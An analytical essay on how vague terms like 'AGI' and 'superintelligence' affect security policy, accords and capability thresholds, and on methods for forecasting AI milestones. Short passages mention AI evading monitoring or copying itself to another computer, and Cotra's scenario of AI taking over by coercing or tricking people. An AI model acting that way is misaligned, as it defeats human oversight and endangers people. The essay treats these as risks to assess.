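These exercises are the most direct evidence that a person's definition of AGI affects the security policy they recommend, but they can't establish that the definition caused the recommendation. Participants used their own definitions, so someone who already favoured a hard line towards China may have been drawn to a definition that made AGI sound close and decisive. RAND could test the definition's effect by giving half the groups one written definition and the other half a different one, then comparing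 their advice. The exercises are also a limited guide to real crises. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes them as two-hour games intended to help people prepare, not to predict events.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a RAND exercise, but about a specific danger: a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercise was run in ten sessions with 119 participants. Officials in that scenario have to find out what the virus does and how to contain it, but they don't need to decide whether the model that designed it was AGI. In *Two Moonshots*, by contrast, participants had to judge whether China's schedule and the company's claim were believable, and then whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage.

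### What governments have agreed to under these names

Governments have used "AGI" and "superintelligence" in proposals, laws and diplomatic announcements, but very little in these texts obliges anyone to act when such AI arrives.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report urged the United States to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress, and its recommendations are not binding. The comparison fits badly because the Manhattan Project had a particular device to build, whereas officials told to acquire AGI would first have to choose a definition. Their choice would change the budget, since a system that does most paid work may need a large robotics programme, while one that automates AI research mainly needs chips, electricity and researchers.

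The label can also distort comparisons between countries, because the number of national programmes aimed at AGI is a poor guide to which country is ahead. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, an American think-tank that studies technological competition, says that China has at least two such programmes that are open about their aim. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence concentrates on fundamental research and training, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on safe systems informed by cognitive science and neuroscience. The memo contrasts them with the United States, which has no national programme with AGI in its name. But OpenAI, an American company, has had AGI in its charter since 2018 and has raised tens of billions of dollars.

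In December 2025 Congress did write the label into law. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rival countries are doing and propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due in early 2027. The breadth of the term does little harm here, since the committee's task is to look ahead and it can specify in its report which kinds of AI it means. The breadth would matter more if Congress later tied spending or restrictions to the term.

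President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company can appoint an auditor today, whether or not superintelligence ever exists, so readers can learn almost nothing from the title about what the signatories have agreed to do.

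Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued Washington's use of it. In their announcements, the two governments committed to further talks, with the next exchange due by November, but set no limit on any AI system.

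The two names could cause trouble later if American negotiators think the talks concern systems more capable than any person while the Chinese side wants to discuss present-day AI, including military uses or access to chips. But the difference may also have helped, because diplomats often agree on vague wording so that each government can describe a meeting in its own way at home. There is no sign so far that the names have delayed the talks.

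### How a specific threshold triggers action

AI companies have meanwhile written rules based on particular capabilities, which can be applied without deciding whether a model is AGI. A company names a dangerous capability in advance and lists the safeguards it would require. It then tests each new model. If the model has the capability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company has to apply the safeguards before it goes further.

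In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the top level for cyber attacks, Critical, includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach that level, and it paused any internal work with it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model for cyber. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

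In the week that people began to argue about whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI had already restricted it. It had taken its first precautions while still unsure what the model could do. A company can act on a suspicion about cyber skills because it can limit its response to the people and uses that could turn those skills into attacks. If it only suspected that a model was AGI, it would not know what to restrict.

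Separate thresholds also let a developer reach different conclusions about the same model, which a single verdict on whether it is "transformative" would not. Anthropic's rules distinguish CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

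The Mythos 5 judgement also shows that people can still disagree about whether a model meets a specific threshold. "Significant" help for a well-resourced team sounds close to the threshold, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. The later dispute over Mythos 5.2 and AI research was similar. In each case the company judged its own model, much as OpenAI could once have declared AGI by itself. An outside evaluator could reduce that conflict of interest, and would have an easier job than the Microsoft panel because people can test whether a model breaks into a network.

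Governments could use similar triggers, and Sarma and colleagues suggest two for deciding when to abandon plans that assume slow progress. The first is AI that completes several-week software projects without human help, and the second is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The software trigger is fairly easy to test, but the research trigger is harder because estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic range from about twofold to twelvefold depending on what people measure. A government would have to name the measure in advance, or it would argue about "half of AI research" as OpenAI and Microsoft might have argued about "most economically valuable work".

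Thresholds can also miss harms that no single model causes. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations can fall gradually as thousands of firms adopt ordinary AI tools, none of which would trigger a rule about weapons or cyber attacks. Several models could each stay just below a threshold and still be dangerous together, for instance if one finds flaws in software and another writes the attacks. A fixed list of dangers also leaves out those discovered after it was written.

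### Whether a shared word hides disagreement

Some critics think the term "AGI" does harm before anyone puts it in a contract. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that it creates an "illusion of consensus" among researchers. They say the term is so familiar that people assume they agree about what the field is trying to build, so they don't discuss what it should build.

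In *Unsocial Intelligence*, three of the same researchers, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), had earlier compared definitions of AGI and found that they rest on different views of what is worth doing. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed that an AI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks. A laboratory trying to pass the coffee test would hire roboticists, while one trying to pass the money test might build a trading program, and both could tell the public that they were working towards AGI.

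Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when people use a disputed word as if its meaning were settled, but they consider disagreement about words such as "privacy" and "fairness" useful because it brings out conflicting values. They exempt *Levels of AGI* from their criticism because it openly raises the question of why accounts of AGI differ. They want the field to pursue many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people, instead of a single goal.

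The Microsoft clause fits another of their objections, to what they call "generality debt", the habit of relying on a tool's generality to put off difficult decisions, which then take more work later. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract in 2019 without a workable test for AGI, and spent part of the next seven years trying to supply one or do without it. But the clause is also evidence that the illusion can wear off. Once billions of dollars depended on the word, the companies noticed that it was vague and drafted terms that avoided relying on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their claim about the illusion with examples of careless usage and of rival definitions, which show that the conditions for it exist, but not how many researchers or officials hold it.

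A defender of the broad label could reply that politics needs a word most people can remember. Few voters or ministers will follow a debate about CB-2, while "superintelligence" gets their attention at once. A broad word also lets people with different worries support the same demand. The Center for AI Safety published a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no capability or threshold. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, each of whom would have found something to object to in a list of twelve thresholds.

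The reply is somewhat persuasive, and the two agreements of September 2026 seem to support it, since they brought together companies that compete fiercely and governments that distrust each other. But neither agreement shows that the label was necessary. China joined the talks while calling them an AI dialogue. It may also have been easy to sign an accord that required so little, and a coalition united by a vague word could split once someone proposes a binding limit on a particular capability.

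Broad terms are also useful in planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A ministry could likewise use "AGI by 2030" as a demanding scenario to reveal weaknesses in its plans. For the scenario to be useful, though, planners would soon have to specify what the AI does.

European law combines a broad category with specific risks. The EU's AI Act has a special class for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which is as much an umbrella term as AGI. But the Act gives officials a practical starting point, since it presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can then follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they are meeting their duties. It names four risks that they must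 assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A company that signs the code must say in advance how much of each risk it would accept, and it should not release a model that exceeds that level. It must also look for serious risks outside the list, which partly answers the objection that lists go out of date. "Loss of control" is still a broad heading, so a company has to break it down into things it can test, such as whether a model evades monitoring or copies itself to another computer. Better algorithms weaken the computing threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the class, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

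## How to forecast by capability, sector or mechanism

Companies that sign the EU's code have to break "loss of control" down into behaviour they can test, and forecasters can do the same with an umbrella term. Chess provides an early success. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues call this an exception to a generally poor record. They suggest that most earlier forecasts may have failed because their targets, such as machine intelligence in general, were much less specific than a chess rating.

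One success proves little, and few skills have a rating scale with thirty years of data. Kasparov's defeat also changed little outside chess. A target can be precise and easy to forecast without mattering to anyone's plans, so a forecaster should begin by deciding what the forecast is for.

### From a decision to a forecast

Suppose a government agency is considering a rule that hospitals must repair newly published software flaws within three days instead of a month. It could get a useful forecast in five steps:

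1. Start from the decision. The rule would take two years to bring in, and the agency wants it in force before the chance that hospitals need it reaches 10 per cent.
2. Name the mechanism. Attackers can read about a flaw as soon as it becomes public, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it.
3. Choose a milestone that people can observe. In a public institute's tests, a model turns at least half of a set of new flaws in hospital software into working attacks within a day, without human help.
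4. Forecast the milestone. The agency extends the trend in past test results, asks several specialists to adjust it, and records their 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates.
5. State how the milestone depends on other developments. It would come sooner if AI sped up AI research, and it would matter less if AI also repaired the flaws.

If the 10 per cent date is January 2029 and the median is January 2031, the agency has to start work in January 2027. If it planned around the median, it would start two years late. A forecast of AGI would not help, because a model could pass the hospital test without being able to do most other kinds of work.

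The third step is usually the hardest. A good milestone bears on the decision, is reasonably easy to forecast, is concrete enough that people can tell whether it has been reached, and depends only on what AI can do. Few milestones meet all four criteria. The chess rating met all of them except that it didn't bear on the decision. Unemployment matters a great deal to a finance ministry, but it depends on interest rates and employment law as well as on AI. The ministry still has to forecast unemployment, because it pays the benefits whatever the cause.

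Forecasters also need to state their assumptions. They may be predicting when AI could do something or when people will use it. Some give only their own judgement, while others have already adjusted it towards other experts' views. Many assume that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown comes first. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance of a milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance, which is the figure a planner needs, is then 30 per cent.

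### Drexler's separate services

In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler made an early case for considering alternatives to a single general machine. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or training another system. Together they could do whatever a general intelligence could, including building new services as people needed them. No single system would need broad abilities or long-term goals of its own.

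If several separate systems together automated most work, the two Metaculus questions about general AI could still stay open for years, because both require a single unified system. A forecaster interested in jobs or weapons should therefore ask whether any combination of systems can do the task. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Drexler's report as evidence that other forms of advanced AI could also transform society, and note that researchers had made little effort to forecast them.

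AI development since 2019 has only partly matched Drexler's picture. Developers have gotten translation, programming and much else from the same large models instead of building a separate system for each. But companies often run those models as many separate agents, each with a limited task and limited permissions, which looks more like what Drexler described.

### Cotra's thresholds for research and production

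Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, names stages on the way to very powerful AI. She argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that definitions matter more as the expected date gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median estimate of the wait.

Her method is to ask what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it disappeared. In every major sector today, output would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters do most of the heavy work on a farm, but they don't drive themselves out to harvest the crop. Cotra defines three thresholds beyond this:

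- Adequacy is when machines can first produce some output by themselves, however little.
- Parity is when removing the AI would first slow the sector down more than removing all the people.
- Supremacy is when removing the people would first increase output.

The first row below follows her farming example. The other rows use invented numbers to illustrate possible thresholds in AI research.

| Situation | People and machines together | Machines alone | People alone |
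|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100 | 0 | Below 10 |
| Research just past adequacy | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Research just past parity | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Research just past supremacy | 100 | 101 | 5 |

The losses from removing people and from removing machines don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because each makes the other more productive. At parity in this table, a company that dismissed its researchers would lose 60 per cent of its progress. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as a loss of less than 25 per cent, which she now places somewhat beyond parity. Computers have already reached supremacy in chess, because adding a person would only raise the cost if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

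Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones. She chose these two domains because she expects them to set the pace for the rest. Earlier in 2026 she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not have been shocked if it already had. She expected parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, or about five years in all. She made the last interval short because parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. Production would then pass its three thresholds mainly as companies rolled out AI and built enough robots for it to operate.

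Those intervals may already be out of date. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The thresholds are precise but hard to observe, because no company will dismiss its researchers to test them. Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. Forecasters who want to score their predictions would need a substitute test, such as a month-long trial in which AI agents run a research project while people only watch. Cotra thinks that by the time of production supremacy, every country would depend on an automated military and AI systems could easily take over, so that milestone would come far too late to serve as a warning.

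### One vivid target for one risk

Cotra is professionally interested in whether AI could take over the world, and for that purpose she proposes a single target, "self-sufficient AI". She defines it in an earlier issue of Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems, with its chips, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would soon shut down too. She thinks AI could also take over without being self-sufficient, by forcing or tricking people into doing the physical work.

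Self-sufficiency depends on both what AI can do and how widely companies deploy it. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own operations, and she wants the forecast to show who disagrees. At the start of 2026, she thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee and Cotra disagree by decades in their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years. His median is about fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

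Because the target is concrete, the debate quickly shows where Cotra and Lee differ. According to Cotra, Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His doubts are about the robots, because human hands have a sense of touch that machines can't yet match, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is useless to most businesses. He estimates that getting from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks poor control software holds back today's humanoid robots more than poor bodies do.

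They also disagree about how many robots such a population would need. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, factories would have built a million robots in under seven years, 100 million in just over 13, and a billion in nearly 17. At that rate, Cotra's "millions" of bodies fit her ten-year forecast if the robots last, but Lee's numbers do not.

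Cotra and Lee both accept that a weaker milestone could come before full self-sufficiency. People with little expertise could do physical work while an AI directed them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Cotra expects one or more of these weaker milestones to be more relevant to policy than full self-sufficiency. The vivid target of full self-sufficiency is still a good starting point, since a forecaster can derive the weaker milestones by asking how many people the AI would still need and how skilled they would have to be.

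### From an automated coder to AI that beats top experts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes the most frequent forecasts of separate stages. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. The group defines its stages mostly by what a company would rather give up, much as Cotra defines parity. The August forecasts below come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the November ones from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

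| Stage | Definition | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | August medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | November: likely during 2027 |
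| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | November: 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

The August medians assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. People who expect a long pause should use later dates.

In August the group explained a simple way to date the automated coder. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model takes the uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder:

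5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows how the date moves when one input changes.

| Inputs | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
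| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | September 2028 |

The present uplift is in dispute. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April, but people may well overrate tools they use all day. Choosing one source over the other moves the forecast date for the automated coder by 20 months. But anyone who disagrees with the forecast can see which number to argue about, which is rarely possible when a forecast gives only a date for AGI.

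The group's full model can also use METR's time horizons or company revenue instead of uplift. All three gave similar dates, which is only mildly reassuring because the rest of the model is the same each time. The group had earlier been wary of using revenue. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calculated that leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but noted that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI.

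The forecasts have moved quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August it had moved to November 2027. Lifland's forecast changed even more between August, when he gave even odds of an automated coder by January 2030, and November, when he joined the others in expecting the superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

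The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to convert METR's estimate into a date for the superhuman researcher, and got results from February 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the update, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

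Forecasting each stage separately can also reveal a disagreement that a single date would hide. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum LessWrong, one participant expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did but expected top-expert-dominating AI later. The two might have given the same year if asked only about "AGI".

### Questions and scales by field

The AI Futures Project and Cotra concentrate on AI research because they expect it to drive other developments. A health ministry or a school system needs forecasts closer to its own work. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about many separate developments and reports how widely the answers vary. For instance, the experts disagree sharply about the Millennium Prize Problems, which is useful for a university to know when planning its mathematics department.

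In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators, which are scales for rating AI rather than forecasts. They cover nine areas, including language, social interaction, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth is roughly human ability. The first ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 in every area, but they described systems from 2024 and are now old.

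Scales like these let a forecaster estimate separately when AI will reach level 4 at handling objects, which matters to a care home, and when it will reach level 4 in language, which matters more to a translation agency. They are less suited to extending a line through past ratings, as Russell and Norvig did for chess, because the levels are verbal descriptions and the step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3.

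### The record so far

Cotra has published one of the few scored sets of component forecasts. In December 2024 she answered 11 questions about the end of 2025, and she reviews the results in Planned Obsolescence. Five concerned benchmarks, and she overestimated progress on all but FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. About a week after she answered, OpenAI announced a model that raised the top FrontierMath score from roughly 2 to 24 per cent. She did fine on four questions about OpenAI's risk categories and somewhat overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

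Her largest error was on revenue. She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, which was 44 per cent below the actual figure of about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion for 2024. A friend of hers put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. If she had applied the same growth rate to that figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion, which is 21 per cent too low.

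She overestimated models' benchmark scores and underestimated their revenue. A single forecast date for AGI would have hidden both errors, which were in opposite directions. She also could not have checked that date at the end of 2025, because it would still have been in the future. But her 11 answers are too few to show whether she tends to make these errors or was unlucky that year.

*AI 2027* has a similarly uneven record. In an early review, its authors estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A passage quoted on the blog Second Thoughts breaks that average down, with AI's uplift at only 17 per cent of the predicted level and revenue at 80 per cent. Revenue later overtook the forecast. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If they are right, uplift,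 which had lagged furthest behind, is now ahead of the scenario, though the two estimates may not measure it in the same way.

The group's own model forecast this component badly. The group now infers from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave that less than a 4 per cent chance. The group has considered several explanations but reached no strong conclusions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model had complained that nobody could test it until an automated coder arrived or 2031 ended, and had asked for smaller milestones with a public record. The speed of research turned out to be one such milestone, and it provided a test of the model within a year.

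The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the median expert on its panel underestimates progress on benchmarks, the opposite of Cotra's error in 2025. Specific questions make it clear sooner that a forecaster was wrong, and about what, but they evidently don't make forecasters accurate.

Very few of these forecasts have resolved. Nobody has shown that AI has passed any of Cotra's six milestones or the AI Futures Project's three stages. Cotra's next 19 predictions close on 31 December 2026. Some usefully pair an easier task with a harder one from the same field. For example, she was about 80 per cent confident that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests by that date, and equally confident that it would not be able to organise a wedding for 100. Each pair brackets AI's ability in one field and gives a result within a year, although she expects to rely on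 well-informed friends to judge some of the tasks.

The same list shows how to state the dependence between forecasts. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, 5 per cent for top-expert-dominating AI and 2.5 per cent for self-sufficient AI. She thought each of the last two would come about mainly through the one before it. Her figures therefore imply roughly even odds of the second if the first happens, and of the third if the second happens. A reader who learned that AI had automated AI research could update the other two forecasts at once.

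### Whether a planner can still get one date

Separate forecasts for six milestones may not help someone choosing a career or planning a research programme, who wants a single date by which her work must have paid off. A deliberately loose target, such as the point at which AI changes society so much that earlier plans stop working, describes that deadline better than a precise test of how many office jobs AI can do. People could argue for years about whether the loose target had been reached, but that matters less for a private plan because nobody has to score it.

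Separate forecasts can give a planner a deadline if she first identifies what would make her work useless. Suppose a researcher is developing a way for human engineers to check AI-written code, and expects nobody to need it once an automated coder exists. Her project would finish in April 2030. In his August forecast, Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance of an automated coder by April 2030, which leaves her a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time. On Lifland's forecast, her chance is just under 50 per cent.

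Both medians fall before April 2030, so a planner who looked only at the median would give up the long project on either forecast. The full forecasts let her compare it with a quick project that would certainly finish in time. To be the better choice, the long project would have to be worth more than ten times as much as the quick one on Kokotajlo's forecast, but only a little over twice as much on Lifland's. Both men have since moved to earlier dates, which strengthens the case for the quick project. A colleague who studies retraining for office workers would instead need a forecast of when firms will adopt AI, and might have many more years.

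The deadline is harder to estimate when several events could make the work useless. If the researcher sees a 30 per cent chance of an automated coder before she finishes and a 20 per cent chance that regulators will already have chosen another method, the chance of at least one is 44 per cent if the two are independent. It could be as low as 30 per cent if regulators would act only after an automated coder arrived, or as high as 50 per cent if the two never happened together. She therefore has to judge how the events are connected as well as how likely each one is.

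It is unwise to base a whole plan on an estimate of the deadline, even a good one. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. The researcher could release a rough version of her method in 2027 and keep improving it as long as engineers still check code.

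## Where disaggregated forecasts go wrong

The researcher with the long project had to judge the connection between only two threats. A forecast with ten parts has many more connections to judge, so it leaves much more room for error. Splitting a forecast can distort it as badly as putting everything under "AGI" does, making it too high or too low.

### Ten steps at 60 per cent

Suppose a forecaster thinks ten things must all happen before some AI system arrives, and gives each a 60 per cent chance. If she multiplies the ten numbers, she gets

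0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 per cent. As with the five components, this assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that the first step has a 60 per cent chance, and each later step has a 90 per cent chance once all the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability is then

0.6 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.23,

or 23 per cent, which is 38 times as high.

A forecaster could say 60 per cent when asked about a later step by itself, even if that step depends on the earlier ones. For example, suppose the first step has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the second has a 90 per cent chance if the first succeeds and a 15 per cent chance if it fails. The second step's overall chance is then 60 per cent. To multiply correctly, she has to estimate the probability of the tenth step assuming the first nine have succeeded.

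### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a disaggregated forecast for an Open Philanthropy contest. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems deployed at scale by 2043 and costing no more than $25 an hour, including training and any robot bodies.

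| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
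| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The five technical steps account for most of the forecast's low probability. Their probabilities multiply to 1.1 per cent, so the chance would be only about 1 per cent even if war, regulation and the other derailments were ruled out.

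The hardest step concerns the cost of running the AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less efficient than the human brain, in both cost and energy, and would improve by at most about 100 times within 15 years. To match the brain, software would have to make up the remaining factor of 1,000. They thought this was possible because nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. Their 80 per cent range for that amount ran from a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation to ten thousand times as much.

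"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" admits that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defends its own on two points. First, it argues that its steps allow for parallel paths because they don't depend on any particular algorithm. Its one firm technical commitment is to ordinary semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. Second, it considers how success at each step would change the next. In a world on course for AGI, it expects companies to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today, but it also expects more regulation and a higher risk of war, since workers would fear for their jobs and rival states for their power.

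The defence covers the charge that the steps were treated as independent, but some of the steps, such as fast learning, may not be necessary. An AI that started learning nursing in 2033 at human speed could be ready by 2043, and every copy would have the skill from the start. However, dropping the requirement for fast learning raises the forecast probability only to 1 per cent.

A critic could also argue that the right algorithms would attract enormous investment and help engineers with everything else. If she kept the estimates of 60 per cent for algorithms and all five for derailment, but raised fast learning to 80 per cent, running costs to 50, robots to 80 and production to 70, she would get 5 per cent, nearly 13 times the published figure. The 0.4 per cent figure is therefore fragile, but the broader claim that it is hard to get above 10 per cent holds up fairly well. Reaching 10 per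 cent would require a geometric mean of 79 per cent across the ten steps, compared with 58 per cent in the published estimates.

The figure is low in large part because the target requires several conditions to be met together, including a limit on price. An AGI that was as intelligent as a person, wrote well-cited scientific papers and advised governments would not count if it cost too much to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning progress by 2043 and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100. Their estimate of "less than 1 per cent" therefore does not mean that they expected AI to change little by 2043.

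### Whether multiplying stages is a fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks forecasters should not use this method at all. The Alignment Forum entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or less than 2 per cent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

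Yudkowsky argues that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. A forecaster who never gives a stage more than 90 per cent can't get more than 35 per cent for an event with ten stages, or more than 12 per cent for one with twenty. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this, because they have learned to distrust numbers like 98 per cent. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology". *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, also claims that the approach gives systematically low answers, for instance about AI takeover.

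Multiplying the probabilities of several stages correctly gives the probability that all of them happen, provided each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Errors come from inaccurate probabilities or from including stages that the event doesn't need. Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong in August 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The entry concedes this, and its stronger objection is to the 50 per cent that Silver gave each of the last two stages.

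Splitting a question also has a practical benefit, since a person who answers in one go may forget that AGI needs chips and electricity. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* describes how superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, begin a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones. But support theory suggests that a long list of requirements makes failure easier to imagine, so a forecaster who uses one may overestimate the chance of failure.

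Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply stages goes too far. A forecaster can test her numbers by working backwards. If she would have put the outcome at 30 per cent without splitting it into ten steps, the steps have to average about 89 per cent each for their product to match, and she can ask whether she believes that.

### Routes that nobody listed

Splitting a forecast also goes wrong when an event can happen in several ways and the forecaster thinks of only some of them. If she lists three independent routes to a damaging AI-run cyber attack and gives each a 10 per cent chance, her combined forecast is 27 per cent. If she has missed two more such routes that are just as likely, the right figure is 41 per cent, and checking her arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

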